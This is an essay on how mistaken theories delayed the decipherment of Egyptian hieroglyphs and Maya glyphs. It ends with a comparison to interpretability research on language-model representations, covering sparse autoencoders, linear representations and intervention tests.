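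On 7 May 1959, before Proskouriakoff's paper came out, Thompson conceded in a letter to her that her work would upset "a cherished theory of mine", but added that "theories are made to be upset". He had believed that the Maya stood too far above other peoples to record their own wars and triumphs on their monuments. He enclosed material on the toothache and frog glyphs from his unpublished catalogue of signs. Yet in the same year he published his long attack on Knorozov's syllabic readings. Thompson could accept that the inscriptions contained history without accepting that scribes spelled words by sound, because Proskouriakoff's argument depended only on dates, pictures and the positions of glyphs.

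Proskouriakoff did not advocate phonetic reading herself. In 1961 she doubted that anyone would ever be able to put whole passages into spoken Maya. She warned that even a complete reading might leave their meaning obscure, because colonial Maya texts written in Roman letters are full of metaphors that nobody understands.

She also said her "dynastic hypothesis" was far from established to everyone's satisfaction, partly because no other city had yet produced such a tidy sequence of reigns. At Yaxchilan she found the two glyphs with the dates of a king who came to the throne in AD 752, whom she called Bird Jaguar after the pictures in his name. She had no accession date for an earlier lord, whom she called Shield Jaguar, but supposed that he was Bird Jaguar's predecessor. On another monument, a different name that included a bat and a jaguar followed Bird Jaguar's accession date, and she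 could not decide whether it referred to an heir, a co-ruler or a high official.

### The kings of Palenque

Proskouriakoff's method could establish when a king was born and which glyphs named him, but not how his name was pronounced. "Bird Jaguar," for example, describes what a king's name glyph depicts. Phonetic readings could supply the pronunciation, but they depended on words whose meaning scholars already knew from other evidence. Royal names were such words, because their fixed position after a birth or accession glyph identified them as names.

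Researchers combined the two kinds of evidence at a conference in Palenque from 14 to 22 December 1973. Linda Schele and Peter Mathews, then an undergraduate, searched the city's inscriptions for names and the dates attached to them. Their resulting paper, *Lords of Palenque*, reconstructs the reigns of six rulers. The conference's *Preface* calls the dynastic findings of Schele, Mathews and Floyd Lounsbury the highlight of the meeting.

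The greatest of the six is the king buried under the Temple of the Inscriptions. His birth date occurs four times in the city's texts, each time followed by the upended frog. Palenque never used the toothache glyph, so Mathews and Schele had to identify its accession glyphs from the way they connected the dates. One inscription in the temple gives an interval of 12.9.8 between the king's birth and accession:

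12 × 360 + 9 × 20 + 8 = 4,508 days

He therefore became king in AD 615 at the age of twelve, the kind of accession Thompson had thought unlikely. He died in 683 at eighty. His successor took the throne 132 days later, and the next king took it 103 days after that successor died. These short gaps are good evidence that the list is right, since dates chosen for some other purpose would be unlikely to place each accession so soon after the previous king's death.

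Scholars had been calling the first of these kings "Sun Shield" or "Subject A". The main sign of his name is a shield, and a colonial dictionary of Yucatec gives two words for shield, *chimal* and *pacal*, so the picture alone doesn't show which one was meant. David Kelley read the syllabic spelling of the name, *pa-ca-la*, which showed that the king was called Pacal, now spelled Pakal.

A tracing of a now-lost stone slab shows half of Pacal's birth date, followed by the frog, a bird's head that appears elsewhere with a shield for an eye, and *pa-ca-la*. The date and the frog identify the man, and the syllables give his name. Anyone who rejected Knorozov's approach now had to explain why the signs, read as syllables, happened to spell "shield" beside the birth date of a king whose name scribes also wrote with a picture of a shield.

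Other names from this period have since been revised. The Penn Museum gives a second example of a phonetic royal name, that of a Tikal king, which it reads as Ah Cacau, "Lord Chocolate". Specialists now read it as Jasaw Chan K'awiil. The new reading did not change his place in the list of Tikal's kings, because that had never depended on how his name sounded.

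## Why the mistaken theories lasted and how much delay they caused

For about nineteen centuries, from Diodorus to Champollion, people believed that Egyptian hieroglyphs were symbols. The belief that Maya glyphs mainly expressed ideas lasted about eighty years, from the 1890s, when scholars lost interest in phonetic readings, to the Palenque meeting of 1973. The delay each theory caused may have been shorter than the time it lasted, because a mistaken theory causes no delay while nobody has the evidence for a better one.

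Four causes could explain why the theories lasted so long. The theories gave some correct results, which people took as proof of the whole theory, and they also produced readings that no discovery could refute. Particular people with authority supported them, and those who had tried to read the signs as sounds had a bad record.

### Partial success

A correct result supports a theory only if that result would be less likely when the theory is false. Horapollo was right that the goose means "son", but he would have been right whether scribes chose the bird for its symbolism or, as they did, for its sound. Calculations with Maya dates likewise come out the same whether or not the rest of the script has syllabic signs.

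Horapollo's correct meanings also explain less about why the mistaken theory lasted than one might expect. An ancient reader could ask an Egyptian priest what the goose meant, but a reader of the 1505 printed edition had no way to check any of the meanings. He did not know which were correct, so they cannot have persuaded him. Partial success became a serious obstacle to deciphering Egyptian only after 1802, when scholars began to read Greek names in Egyptian texts. Each new name confirmed that scribes could spell foreign names by sound, but did not show that they spelled *only* foreign names that way.

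For Maya this was probably the most powerful of the four causes. The calendar results were real, frequent and easy to check. They also influenced who entered the field, which tended to keep it focused on dates. Morley gave Thompson his first job at Chichen Itza, probably because Thompson had taught himself to read Maya dates. Frans Blom complained in a 1924 letter that Morley was interested only in inscriptions, and only in the first part of them, where a long text usually has its date.

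### Readings that nothing could refute

Kircher's method let him read any row of signs as a sentence about Osiris. Thompson had some of the same freedom when he interpreted signs by association, though he at least looked for a Maya or Mexican belief behind each association. Such readings persuade few people, and many of Kircher's contemporaries laughed at his, but no inscription could be used to disprove them, so people who disliked a translation could only blame the translator.

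The foreign-names theory is a useful comparison because a few pharaohs' names were enough to refute it. De Sacy proposed it in 1811, and Champollion had abandoned it by April 1823. It was short-lived partly because scholars after 1811 had far more evidence than their predecessors. But it must also have helped that its supporters could discover the mistake themselves.

A supporter could also delay that discovery by filling gaps in the evidence with what he expected to find. Buchwald and Josefowicz describe Young's lifelong interest in Greek, whose writing system he believed captured thought perfectly. When he found a gap in an ancient text, he filled it according to his expectations of the whole. This is a sensible way to restore a damaged Greek inscription, but the same habit may explain why he added vowels to his reading of the hieroglyphs in "Ptolemy" to match the full Greek spelling, which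 kept him from noticing that several of his sound values were wrong.

### The record of the phonetic readers

Thompson's "limbo" held five men who had tried and failed to read Maya writing phonetically: Brasseur, de Rosny, Charencey, Thomas and Whorf. The more likely each man was to succeed if the script was phonetic, the more his failure counts as evidence that it wasn't.

Suppose somebody starts with even odds that the glyphs are phonetic, and assumes that nobody can succeed if they are not. If each attempt on a phonetic script had a 50 percent chance of success, the probability of five failures in a row would be 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent, so five failures should make him almost certain that the glyphs are not phonetic. If each attempt had only a 10 percent chance, the probability of five failures would be 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. The probability that the glyphs are phonetic would then be 0.59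 / 1.59, or 37 percent, which is no reason to stop trying. The second calculation is much closer to the truth, because none of the five had worked through the texts with a consistent syllabary.

The critics were often right about the details. In an interview for the 2005 documentary *Breaking the Maya Code* (Night Fire Films), David Stuart says that many of Seler's devastating criticisms of Thomas were correct, but that Seler did not necessarily understand Maya writing either. Refuting the consonants Thomas had proposed did not make the glyphs readable.

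This cause mattered much less for Egypt. Before Young, hardly anyone in Europe had tried to read hieroglyphs as sounds, so there was no record of failure to put people off. De Sacy gave up on the demotic alphabet, but Åkerblad and Young continued where he had stopped.

### Authority and the case against Thompson

The symbolic theory of Egyptian writing drew most of its authority from ancient writers. Renaissance scholars reasonably trusted Diodorus, Plotinus and Horapollo because they had lived when priests still used the script. No modern scholar had comparable influence. De Sacy had taught Champollion, but his authority did not stop Champollion from overturning the foreign-names theory.

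The Maya case is different and still disputed. In *Breaking the Maya Code*, Michael Coe accused Thompson of holding the whole field in thrall. Stuart told Night Fire Films that Thompson dominated the study of the glyphs from the 1930s until the 1960s or even the early 1970s. Robinson (1995), *Symbolic victory*, likens him to Arthur Evans, the excavator of Knossos in Crete. Evans revered the Minoans and wanted to keep them apart from the Greeks. Scholars found only after his death in 1941 that the Linear B tablets from Knossos were in Greek and dealt with mundane matters. The parallel is suggestive, but Evans also left most of the tablets unpublished, so his rivals were short of texts, whereas Thompson published a catalogue that his opponents could use.

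César Lizardi Ramos, a Mexican archaeologist, seems to have changed his mind because of Thompson. Beliaev found that Lizardi was very interested in Knorozov's ideas in 1952 but rejected Landa's list as the key to the script in 1955, after reading Thompson's review. Lizardi called the review mocking and bitter but thought its main points important. He may therefore have been persuaded by Thompson's arguments rather than his authority, though it is hard to see how anyone could now separate the two.

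Thompson's influence over other scholars was far from complete. Alberto Ruz, who had discovered Pakal's tomb, wrote in 1955 that scholars should encourage Knorozov's efforts, and complained that the irony in some reviews went beyond the limits of science. Coe himself, as a graduate student in the late 1950s, decided that Thompson was wrong about the age of the Olmec civilization and began research to show it.

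Galina Ershova, a student of Knorozov, makes a more serious accusation than Coe's. In *Yuri Knórosov* (2025), she claims that Thompson realized before anyone else that Knorozov was completely right, and fought him to keep his own position. She is often cited for the view that authority, not Marxism, was the obstacle, but she also calls Thompson's campaign "ideological", so she does not separate the two very clearly.

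Her own article contains good evidence against the accusation. It prints, in Spanish translation, a letter that Thompson sent to Coe in October 1957, to be read again in the year 2000. Thompson predicted that Knorozov would go the way of everyone who had tried such readings, from Cyrus Thomas to Whorf. He told Coe to put the letter inside Thompson's own book on the glyphs and see in 2000 who had been right. A man who secretly knew that he was wrong would be unlikely to arrange for his friends to check. (He also joked that Knorozov's followers would one day find the signature of the sculptor Jacob Epstein on a monument at Piedras Negras, Stela 12. Epigraphers have since found sculptors' signatures on that very stone, though not Epstein's.)

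The letter also gives a proper argument. Thompson had so far counted 296 affixes, the small signs attached to larger ones, and expected to find at least 300. He said this made him more than sure that Knorozov's system had never existed. He did not explain why, but presumably he thought that if Knorozov was right, many of the affixes would have to be syllabic signs, and Mayan has only about eighty syllables of the kind such signs write. This was a real difficulty in 1957, but scribes had several signs for many syllables, and some affixes are logograms or variants of one another.

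In the letter, Thompson names and mocks several colleagues who had sided with Knorozov, including David Kelley. Thompson's opinion had evidently not deterred them.

### How much the Cold War mattered

Other scholars put more weight on politics, and plenty of evidence supports them. Beliaev reports that the *New York Times* announced the decipherment in August 1952 under a subheading about a "red" philologist. Three years later, a Mexican research center that had published Thompson's review dismissed Knorozov's work as Soviet propaganda. Coe himself thought the Marxist-Leninist preface to Knorozov's first article was the main reason for Thompson's hostility. In a 1955 letter that Sheseña prints, Blom wrote that several American colleagues were afraid to write to Knorozov because the authorities might investigate them.

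Fear of that kind would certainly have reduced the number of people willing to test the readings, but it did not keep them out of America. An English translation of the 1952 article appeared in January 1953 in a digest of the Soviet press sponsored by American academic bodies, though hardly anyone seems to have noticed it, and Proskouriakoff made her own translation the same year. Politics did not decide everyone's opinion either, since Coe, who had worked for the CIA, became one of Knorozov's best-known champions.

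The dates are an even better reason to doubt that politics was the main cause. Richard Long attacked Whorf's phonetic readings in 1934, and Thompson dismissed them in 1950, two years before anyone in the West had heard of Knorozov. Whorf was an American who worked for a fire insurance company. The Cold War can explain the tone of Thompson's reply to Knorozov, but Thompson had held the opinion behind it for years.

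Knorozov's behavior, as well as his mistaken readings, also helped his critics. According to Ershova, when he defended his dissertation in Moscow in 1955, he at first refused to explain how he had reached his results. She adds that some people doubted his work because the Novosibirsk mathematicians announced that they had deciphered the script by computer, although he immediately published a refutation.

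Thompson gave up a favorite theory when Proskouriakoff argued against it, but he rejected Knorozov's argument. Proskouriakoff was an American colleague whose argument relied on dates, which Thompson trusted, while Knorozov was a stranger from a hostile country whose article contained errors. The comparison doesn't show which of these differences persuaded Thompson in her case.

### What a better theory could have achieved in Egypt

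One way to measure the delay is to ask what a scholar could have done if he had known that hieroglyphs were a mixed script and that Coptic descended from the same language. In Europe before 1636 he could have done very little, because almost nobody there could learn Coptic. Even in Egypt, medieval Arabic authors accepted that hieroglyphs could have sounds and had access to Coptic, but they never managed to read a word.

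From 1643 this scholar would have had Kircher's Coptic vocabulary and the obelisks in Rome, but no usable bilingual text. Decipherment might still have been possible. In 1802 the German schoolteacher Georg Friedrich Grotefend recognized the names of Darius and Xerxes in Persian cuneiform without a bilingual text, because he knew which kings to expect and who was whose father. The obelisk translation in Ammianus names a king "Ramestes", so a scholar with the right theory might have looked for a cartouche that began with a picture of the sun, like the one in which Champollion eventually read "Ramesses".

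But Grotefend had several related names to check against one another, and a script with only about forty signs. Scholars working from one Egyptian name, taken from a loose translation and poor copies, would have found two or three sound values and had almost nothing to test them on. So missing evidence explains nearly all of the 156 years between Kircher's vocabulary and the discovery of the Rosetta Stone.

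The Stone alone was not enough either, because its surviving hieroglyphs contain only one Greek name. Many more copies of hieroglyphic inscriptions became available from about 1809, when the French began to publish the results of their expedition. A scholar who expected phonetic signs in ordinary Egyptian words might have used these copies and the demotic letters Åkerblad had identified to reach Champollion's position of 1824 ten to fifteen years earlier. Champollion took only about seven months, from September 1822 to April 1823, to go from reading foreign names phonetically to reading ordinary words that way.

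### What a better theory could have achieved for Maya

The usual excuse for Maya scholars is that they had too little to work with. The magazine Discovering Archaeology notes that by the early twentieth century archaeologists had studied only a few sites, such as Copan and Palenque, and had very few texts.

Knorozov's career is the best reply to the objection that earlier scholars lacked material. He made his first readings with Landa's list, three Maya books and a colonial dictionary, and he did not see a Maya ruin until 1991. All three books, Landa's list and a good Yucatec dictionary were in print by the early 1890s. Zoologists identified the rarer animals in the books only later, but a turkey was recognizable without their help. Beliaev reports that in 1955 the American archaeologist Matthew Stirling told reporters that the Soviet claim made little sense, because Russia had so little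 material compared with the Americans. If Knorozov was right, this argument reflected badly on the Americans, who had more material and had not made his readings.

No scholar of the 1890s would have been certain to succeed. Brinton described the script almost correctly in 1879 but could not read any of it. Blom thought it essential to know the Maya language and meant to stay in Yucatán to learn it, but he never found the time. He also planned a symposium on phonetic writing, which apparently never took place, although a colleague had drafted a paper on Mayan linguistics for it. Some of the delay therefore arose because very few people worked on the glyphs and those with good ideas often turned to other work, rather than because of the theory or missing evidence.

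The living Mayan languages would have been a great help to decipherers. At a workshop in Guatemala in 1989, the American scholar Linda Schele was working on a royal name that often appears with scenes of the Maya ball game, and read it as *Ah Pitzlawal*. Robinson describes how a Maya participant began to bounce an imaginary ball, because *pitzlawom* meant "ballplayer" in his language. He could recognize the word only after Schele had supplied its sound, so speakers could not have started the decipherment by themselves, but at any time after 1864 they could have quickly checked readings that scholars brought them.

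After 1952, scholars needed names and titles to test more syllables, so inscriptions on stone became more important. At this stage, the shortage of published texts and Knorozov's mistakes both hindered them.

A rough division of the years would be:

| Script and period | What a scholar with the right theory still lacked | Years lost mainly to the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptian, 1643–1799 | a usable bilingual text and accurate copies | few, if any |
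| Egyptian, 1799–1824 | enough copied inscriptions, until about 1809 | 10 to 15 of 25 |
| Maya, 1864–1892 | complete reproductions of the books | few, if any |
| Maya, 1892–1952 | very little, for the first readings | 35 to 50 of 60 |
| Maya, 1952–1973 | more secure sound values and more published inscriptions | about 10 of 21 |

On these figures, mistaken theories delayed the reading of Egyptian by 10 to 15 years and of Maya by 45 to 60, although the Egyptian theory was more than twenty times as old. Each figure could easily be off by ten years. If a scholar as able as Grotefend could have read the obelisks, the Egyptian delay would be as much as 150 years longer.

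The table also treats theory and evidence as separate, but they affected each other. Maya scholars often did not draw the glyphs between the dates because they expected little from them. Valeriano mistook a royal crown for a basilisk's head partly because he was looking for symbolic animals. The theories made people less careful about copying, and poor copies made the theories harder to disprove. The figures for the theories are therefore probably a little too low.

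### When it was reasonable to hold on

The philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists do not abandon a theory over unsolved problems until they have another to replace it. By this standard, most defenders of the symbolic theory are easy to excuse, because nobody before Young offered them an alternative that let them correctly read even one royal name in hieroglyphs.

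Imre Lakatos, another philosopher of science, proposed a stricter test around 1970. He compared research programs over time and asked whether each led to new predictions that proved correct or only explained away its failures. He also thought that a young program deserved some patience. His test helps to separate Thompson's work on the calendar, which predicted new facts, from his explanations of glyphs through mythology, which almost never did. Thompson's contemporaries did not distinguish the two, but the success of the calendar work gave him little reason to trust the mythological explanations.

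Thompson still had a good case in the 1950s. Attempts to read Maya writing phonetically had failed for ninety years, and Knorozov's first article did not yet establish the vowels of his syllabic signs. Thompson's own experience also gave him reason to distrust a popular refutation and to expect that he would be proved right. In his 1957 letter he recalled that two years earlier everyone had said that radiocarbon dates had destroyed his correlation of the Maya and European calendars, and that he was too stubborn to see it. He now believed that newer radiocarbon results had restored the correlation, and almost all specialists came to accept it.

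He did not hide the evidence, either. He went on compiling his catalogue of glyphs even though he predicted in the same letter that Knorozov and his followers would use it.

A choice that is reasonable for one person can still be bad for a field. Kuhn later pointed out that disagreement among scientists spreads the risk, since some keep working on the old theory while others try the new one. Thompson's stubbornness would have caused very little delay if a dozen people had been testing syllabic readings in the 1950s. Egyptology was luckier, because Young and Champollion were rivals in different countries and neither could discourage the other.

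Thompson's position became much harder to defend during the 1960s, when Kelley's syllabic reading of the name K'ak'upakal gave the phonetic approach the kind of successful prediction that Lakatos had in mind. Lakatos allowed people to stay with a losing program if they admitted that it was losing. But in 1972 Thompson still wrote, as quoted by Robinson, "Maya writing is not syllabic or alphabetic in part or in whole."

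## Could interpretability research misdescribe what neural networks represent?

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, that an automatic training process adjusts. Nobody writes the rules the network ends up following, so interpretability researchers try to work out afterwards how it produces its answers. Like the early students of hieroglyphs, these researchers have plenty of signs that evidently carry information, and many researchers share a theory about what kind of signs these are.

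Most of the networks that interpretability researchers study are language models, which take text and predict what comes next. The text enters as tokens (words or parts of words) and passes through a series of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of numbers called its activations. In Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers, which researchers treat as an arrow in a space of 2,304 dimensions.

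A feature is a property of the text that the network detects and uses, such as being in French. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers also use "feature" for whatever carries this information inside the network. Philosophers call the carrier the "vehicle" and its meaning the "content". When Egyptian scribes wrote "son" with a picture of a goose, the goose was the vehicle and "son" was the content. Horapollo knew that the goose meant "son" but misunderstood how it conveyed that meaning, and interpretability researchers could make the same mistake about networks.

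### One direction, one concept

Researchers first hoped that each number in the list would stand for one concept, but many of the numbers respond to several unrelated things. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that a network instead encodes concepts as directions in its activation space and combines them by addition. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, write it as

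h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

where h is the list of activations and each c is the vector for one concept that is present. In a toy network with three numbers per token, "French" might be (2, 0, 1) and "legal text" (0, 3, 1). A French legal text would then be (2, 3, 2). Subtracting (2, 0, 1) should remove the French and leave the law, so the hypothesis predicts what will happen when somebody tampers with the activations.

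A space of 2,304 dimensions can have only 2,304 directions at right angles to one another, but it can have vastly more that are nearly at right angles. If only a few concepts are present at a time, a network can use the extra directions to represent more concepts with little confusion between them. Researchers call this superposition.

Some people define the hypothesis more loosely. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the claim that information lies in linear subspaces, which are flat regions that can have more than one dimension. Under this definition, a concept may need several directions.

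To find the directions, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller model that they train to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. In the notation of Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the copy of the activations x is, apart from a constant,

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a direction from the list, and each z is a number that gives its strength, which is zero for most directions at any one token. A standard form of training makes the following quantity as small as possible on average:

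‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first part is the error in the copy. The second grows with the total strength of the directions in use, and λ sets the balance between the two. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 times as many directions as there are numbers in an activation, which comes to 73,728 directions for Gemma-2-2B.

Training does not attach a meaning to any direction. To label one, researchers usually collect passages in which it is strongly active and ask a language model what the passages have in common. They then test the label by asking a language model to use it to predict where the direction is active.

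The result is a very long list that gives each direction one meaning, worked out without considering which other directions are active at the same time. Horapollo's *Hieroglyphica* is laid out in much the same way. But Horapollo had no rule for combining his signs, and Kircher could relate his nouns however he liked. The linear representation hypothesis includes an exact rule for combining concepts, which makes it much easier to refute than the symbolic theory was.

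### Changing the count

The best evidence for the framework comes from interventions, in which researchers alter the activations while the network runs and see whether the output changes as they predicted.

Old emails and court rulings often have lines of a fixed width. To continue such a text, a language model has to predict the line breaks without seeing the page. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model was putting the breaks in the right places.

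The researchers found activations that tracked the number of characters since the last line break. When they erased the directions that encoded this count, the model became much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly worse at predicting anything else. They then changed the count in one prompt, which stopped 42 characters into a line with a limit of about 50, just before the word "aluminum", which would not fit. They subtracted the average activations for the real count and added the average for a different one. Doing this in only six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

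Sparse autoencoders have also had practical successes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a largely critical paper, lists a few. One team used a sparse autoencoder's features to find and remove bias in a classifier. Another switched off features to stop a model from writing a certain kind of code, which worked better than the alternatives when training data was scarce. Kantamneni and colleagues note that each study examined a single example and that the comparisons varied in rigor.

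Such results would be very surprising if directions in activation space had nothing to do with what the network represents, but they don't confirm the whole hypothesis. Substituting one count for another shows that the count makes a separate contribution, which a researcher can remove and replace, but not that the count has its own direction, and in this model it doesn't have one.

### A straight line that fits a curve

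Gurnee and colleagues first found that a linear formula could predict the character count from the activations, accounting for 98.5 percent of the variation. A researcher who stopped there would have reported a "character count" direction.

Gurnee and colleagues then computed the average activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages follow a curve that twists through about six dimensions, not a straight line. They think this is an efficient compromise, since a single direction would not separate neighboring counts well enough and a separate dimension for each count would require far too many dimensions. The linear formula worked because a straight line fits well to a curve that runs mostly in one direction, much as Thompson's date arithmetic worked although he had misread a glyph.

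A method related to the sparse autoencoder had divided this curve into ten features. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters, another from about 45 to 65. A label for either could be accurate without showing that the ten are parts of one scale. The labels would also leave out how the network uses the scale. To detect the end of a line, some of the network's components rotate the curve for the current count until it lines up, at a certain offset, with a similar curve for the line width. The match is closest when a particular number of characters remains.

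Gurnee and colleagues regard the features and the curve as two valid descriptions of the same thing, but say that the features impose a "complexity tax" by breaking it into many pieces. Their result counts against the strict version of the hypothesis, in which each concept has one direction. It is compatible with the looser version, because the six dimensions still form a linear subspace. A defender can always allow a concept a few more dimensions, but each addition weakens the claim. The symbolic theory of hieroglyphs similarly survived Zoëga's sign count in a more complicated version.

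The features, which nobody had chosen in advance, also helped Gurnee and colleagues correct a mistake. They had first tried to work without features and made little progress, because they were searching for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* applies the same task to openly available models and compares position features with their automatic labels to find where the labels fail.

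### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

Kircher's method gave meanings even to ornamental hieroglyphs. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders for a similar fault. They took Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to almost 7 billion parameters, and made versions with random parameters, which cannot have learned anything about language. They trained sparse autoencoders on both the original and random versions, had a language model label 100 directions from each autoencoder, and scored the labels.

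In the larger models, the labels for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained ones. The scores fell almost to chance only in a control where the researchers fed a trained network fresh random numbers for each token, so that a repeated word produced different input each time.

The control suggests why the random networks did so well. A random network still turns the same word into similar numbers each time, so a direction that is active on one word can get a label that is true of the text but does not show what the network learned in training. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens each direction responded to. In the trained networks, directions in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in the random networks they stayed tied to one token or a few. The autoencoders had therefore found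 a real difference between the networks that the usual score did not reveal.

Korznikov and colleagues tested the autoencoders on artificial activations whose correct directions were known. They made each activation by adding about 20 vectors from a list of 3,200, in a space of 100 dimensions, so the linear representation hypothesis was true of this data by construction. They then trained four leading designs of sparse autoencoder, each with the correct number of directions. When some vectors were much more common than others, as seems to be the case in real networks, all four designs reproduced about 71 percent of the variation in the data. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the vectors, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. Reproducing the data accurately is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the correct directions. Because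 the hypothesis was true of this data, the errors came from the autoencoders.

They then returned to real language models and compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions that they had held partly at random values.

| Test | Ordinary | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| share of the variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| quality of the labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| picking out a given concept with a few directions | 0.72 | 0.69 |
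| making targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

"Partly random" covers three designs. In one of them, the directions started at random and could then move, as long as their cosine similarity to the starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) Under this rule, a direction that starts at right angles to a target can reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, so these autoencoders could still learn a good deal. The last row of the table is still troubling. Targeted edits are a kind of intervention, and if partly random directions permit equally good edits, a successful edit does not prove that the network itself uses a direction.

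Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders help people read information from activations. The standard tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to answer one question, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each of 113 such questions, they tried several kinds of probe and kept whichever did best on a trial set, as a practitioner might. Adding probes based on sparse autoencoders to five standard methods made the results slightly worse. These probes were selected for only 14 of the questions. They brought no overall gain when data was scarce or unbalanced, and they often did worse than a standard probe on texts that differed from the training examples, such as those in another language.

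This result counts against the autoencoders but hardly against the linear representation hypothesis, because logistic regression, the standard probe that beat them, also fits a single direction in the activations.

### When almost any explanation fits

Interventions protect researchers less than they seemed to from reading their own ideas into a network. In an intervention, researchers change the network's activations and check whether the effect is exactly what a proposed algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues showed that whether a match is good evidence that the network follows the algorithm depends on how freely the researcher can choose what to change.

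In one task, a network completes sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". A simple algorithm could store whether the names follow the order ABAB or ABBA (as here) and use that to choose the answer. To test whether a network works this way, researchers run it on two sentences and move the activations that supposedly hold the order from one run into the other. If the network uses this algorithm, its answer should change to the one the algorithm would give for the moved order.

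But they first have to find the activations that hold the order. They do this by training an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites the activations so that one group of numbers stands for the order. If the map can be any reversible function, Sutter and colleagues proved, a perfect one exists for any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs can in principle be numbered, as texts can.
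- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- Each layer can take on values that lead to any of the possible answers.
- The network has room for the steps of the algorithm in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

In practice, researchers can find such maps even when the last condition fails. In this test, Sutter and colleagues reached 100 percent accuracy on language models with random parameters, which cannot complete the sentences. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model.

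Restricting the test to linear maps makes it stricter, as Lepsius's short list of letters did for readings of Egyptian, but Lepsius had independent evidence for his list. If a network stores some information in a nonlinear way, a linear map may miss it, while a researcher who allows nonlinear maps may find the same information in networks that don't use it. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and do not claim to have solved it. They stress that their proof shows only that a perfect map exists. That map may amount to extreme memorization, and it may not be learnable from limited data or work on new inputs.

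The objection is weak against the line-breaking experiment because Gurnee and colleagues used plain averages for each count and did not train a map to produce the result they wanted.

More than one explanation can satisfy even strict rules. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. This can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The network was small enough to search exhaustively, and they found 85 parts that could each do the whole job alone. Each part had, on average, 535.8 consistent interpretations of its pieces as logical steps. In total, the network's six internal units had more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. When they widened the internal layers from two units to five,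 the typical number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000.

The number of possible explanations fell when researchers trained a network on several tasks at once, at least up to four tasks. They had expected this, because a network that does more tasks has less spare capacity. Similarly, the sounds proposed for Maya signs became more certain once they had to fit the words for "dog" and "eleven" as well as "turkey". A large language model does far more than four tasks, so it might allow fewer explanations in proportion to its size, but nobody can count them.

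Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that having several explanations may be harmless if people only want to predict or control a network. A claim about what the network represents is harder to defend when thousands of incompatible claims pass the same tests.

### Fillers and roles

A network that reverses sequences has to turn 2, 1, 7 into 7, 1, 2. Suppose it has one vector for each number and adds them up. Then 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 have the same sum, so the network can't distinguish them. A defender of the linear representation hypothesis can reply that the concepts are really "2 in first place", "1 in second place" and so on. That works, but it needs a separate vector for every combination of number and position, and it doesn't explain what "2 in first place" has in common with "2 in second place".

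In August 2026, Zhang and McCoy proposed a different account of how networks combine concepts, based on an older idea called tensor product representations. They distinguish fillers, which are the contents, from roles, which are the positions the contents occupy. The network has one vector f for each filler and one vector r for each role, and it combines them in pairs:

h = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ

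The sign ⊗ means multiplying every number in f by every number in r to make a table. Let the filler 2 be (1, 3), the filler 7 be (2, 5), and the roles "first" and "second" be (1, 0) and (0, 1). These roles place the first filler in the left column and the second in the right. The sequence 2, 7 gives the columns (1, 3) and (2, 5), while 7, 2 gives the same columns in reverse order. Adding the fillers without their roles gives (3, 8) for both sequences. In real networks the columns would not be so tidy, but a linear operation can recover each filler as long as the roles are independent of one another.

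Zhang and McCoy tested this on small networks that copied or reversed sequences of six numbers, with 20 possible numbers in each place. Treating every combination of number and place as a concept would take 120 vectors, whereas their account uses 20 fillers (the numbers) and 6 roles (the places). They fitted the account to the networks' activations, then replaced the real activations with the reconstructed ones. The networks still produced the right sequence 99.97 percent of the time. Some networks stored sequences in a way that ordinary linear probes could not fully read.

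They also used sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with subject, verb and object as the roles. For language models, the account explained more than 60 percent of the variation in the activations at the end of the sentence. They then changed the subject of a sentence inside the model, first by copying activations from another sentence and then by using the formula to calculate the difference. The two methods had almost identical effects.

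This last result doesn't settle which account is right. "Linguist as subject" has a fixed vector in the filler-role account too, so a list that treats each combination as a concept would predict the same effect. The two accounts differ over combinations that the researcher has not yet used. If a network has one vector for "linguist" and one for "object", a researcher who has seen linguists only as subjects can still calculate what the vector for "linguist as object" should be. A list of separate concepts gives no way to do this. Zhang and McCoy tested such predictions in an exploratory experiment, and they held for combinations that had been left out. This is perhaps the paper's most interesting result, and it deserves a larger test.

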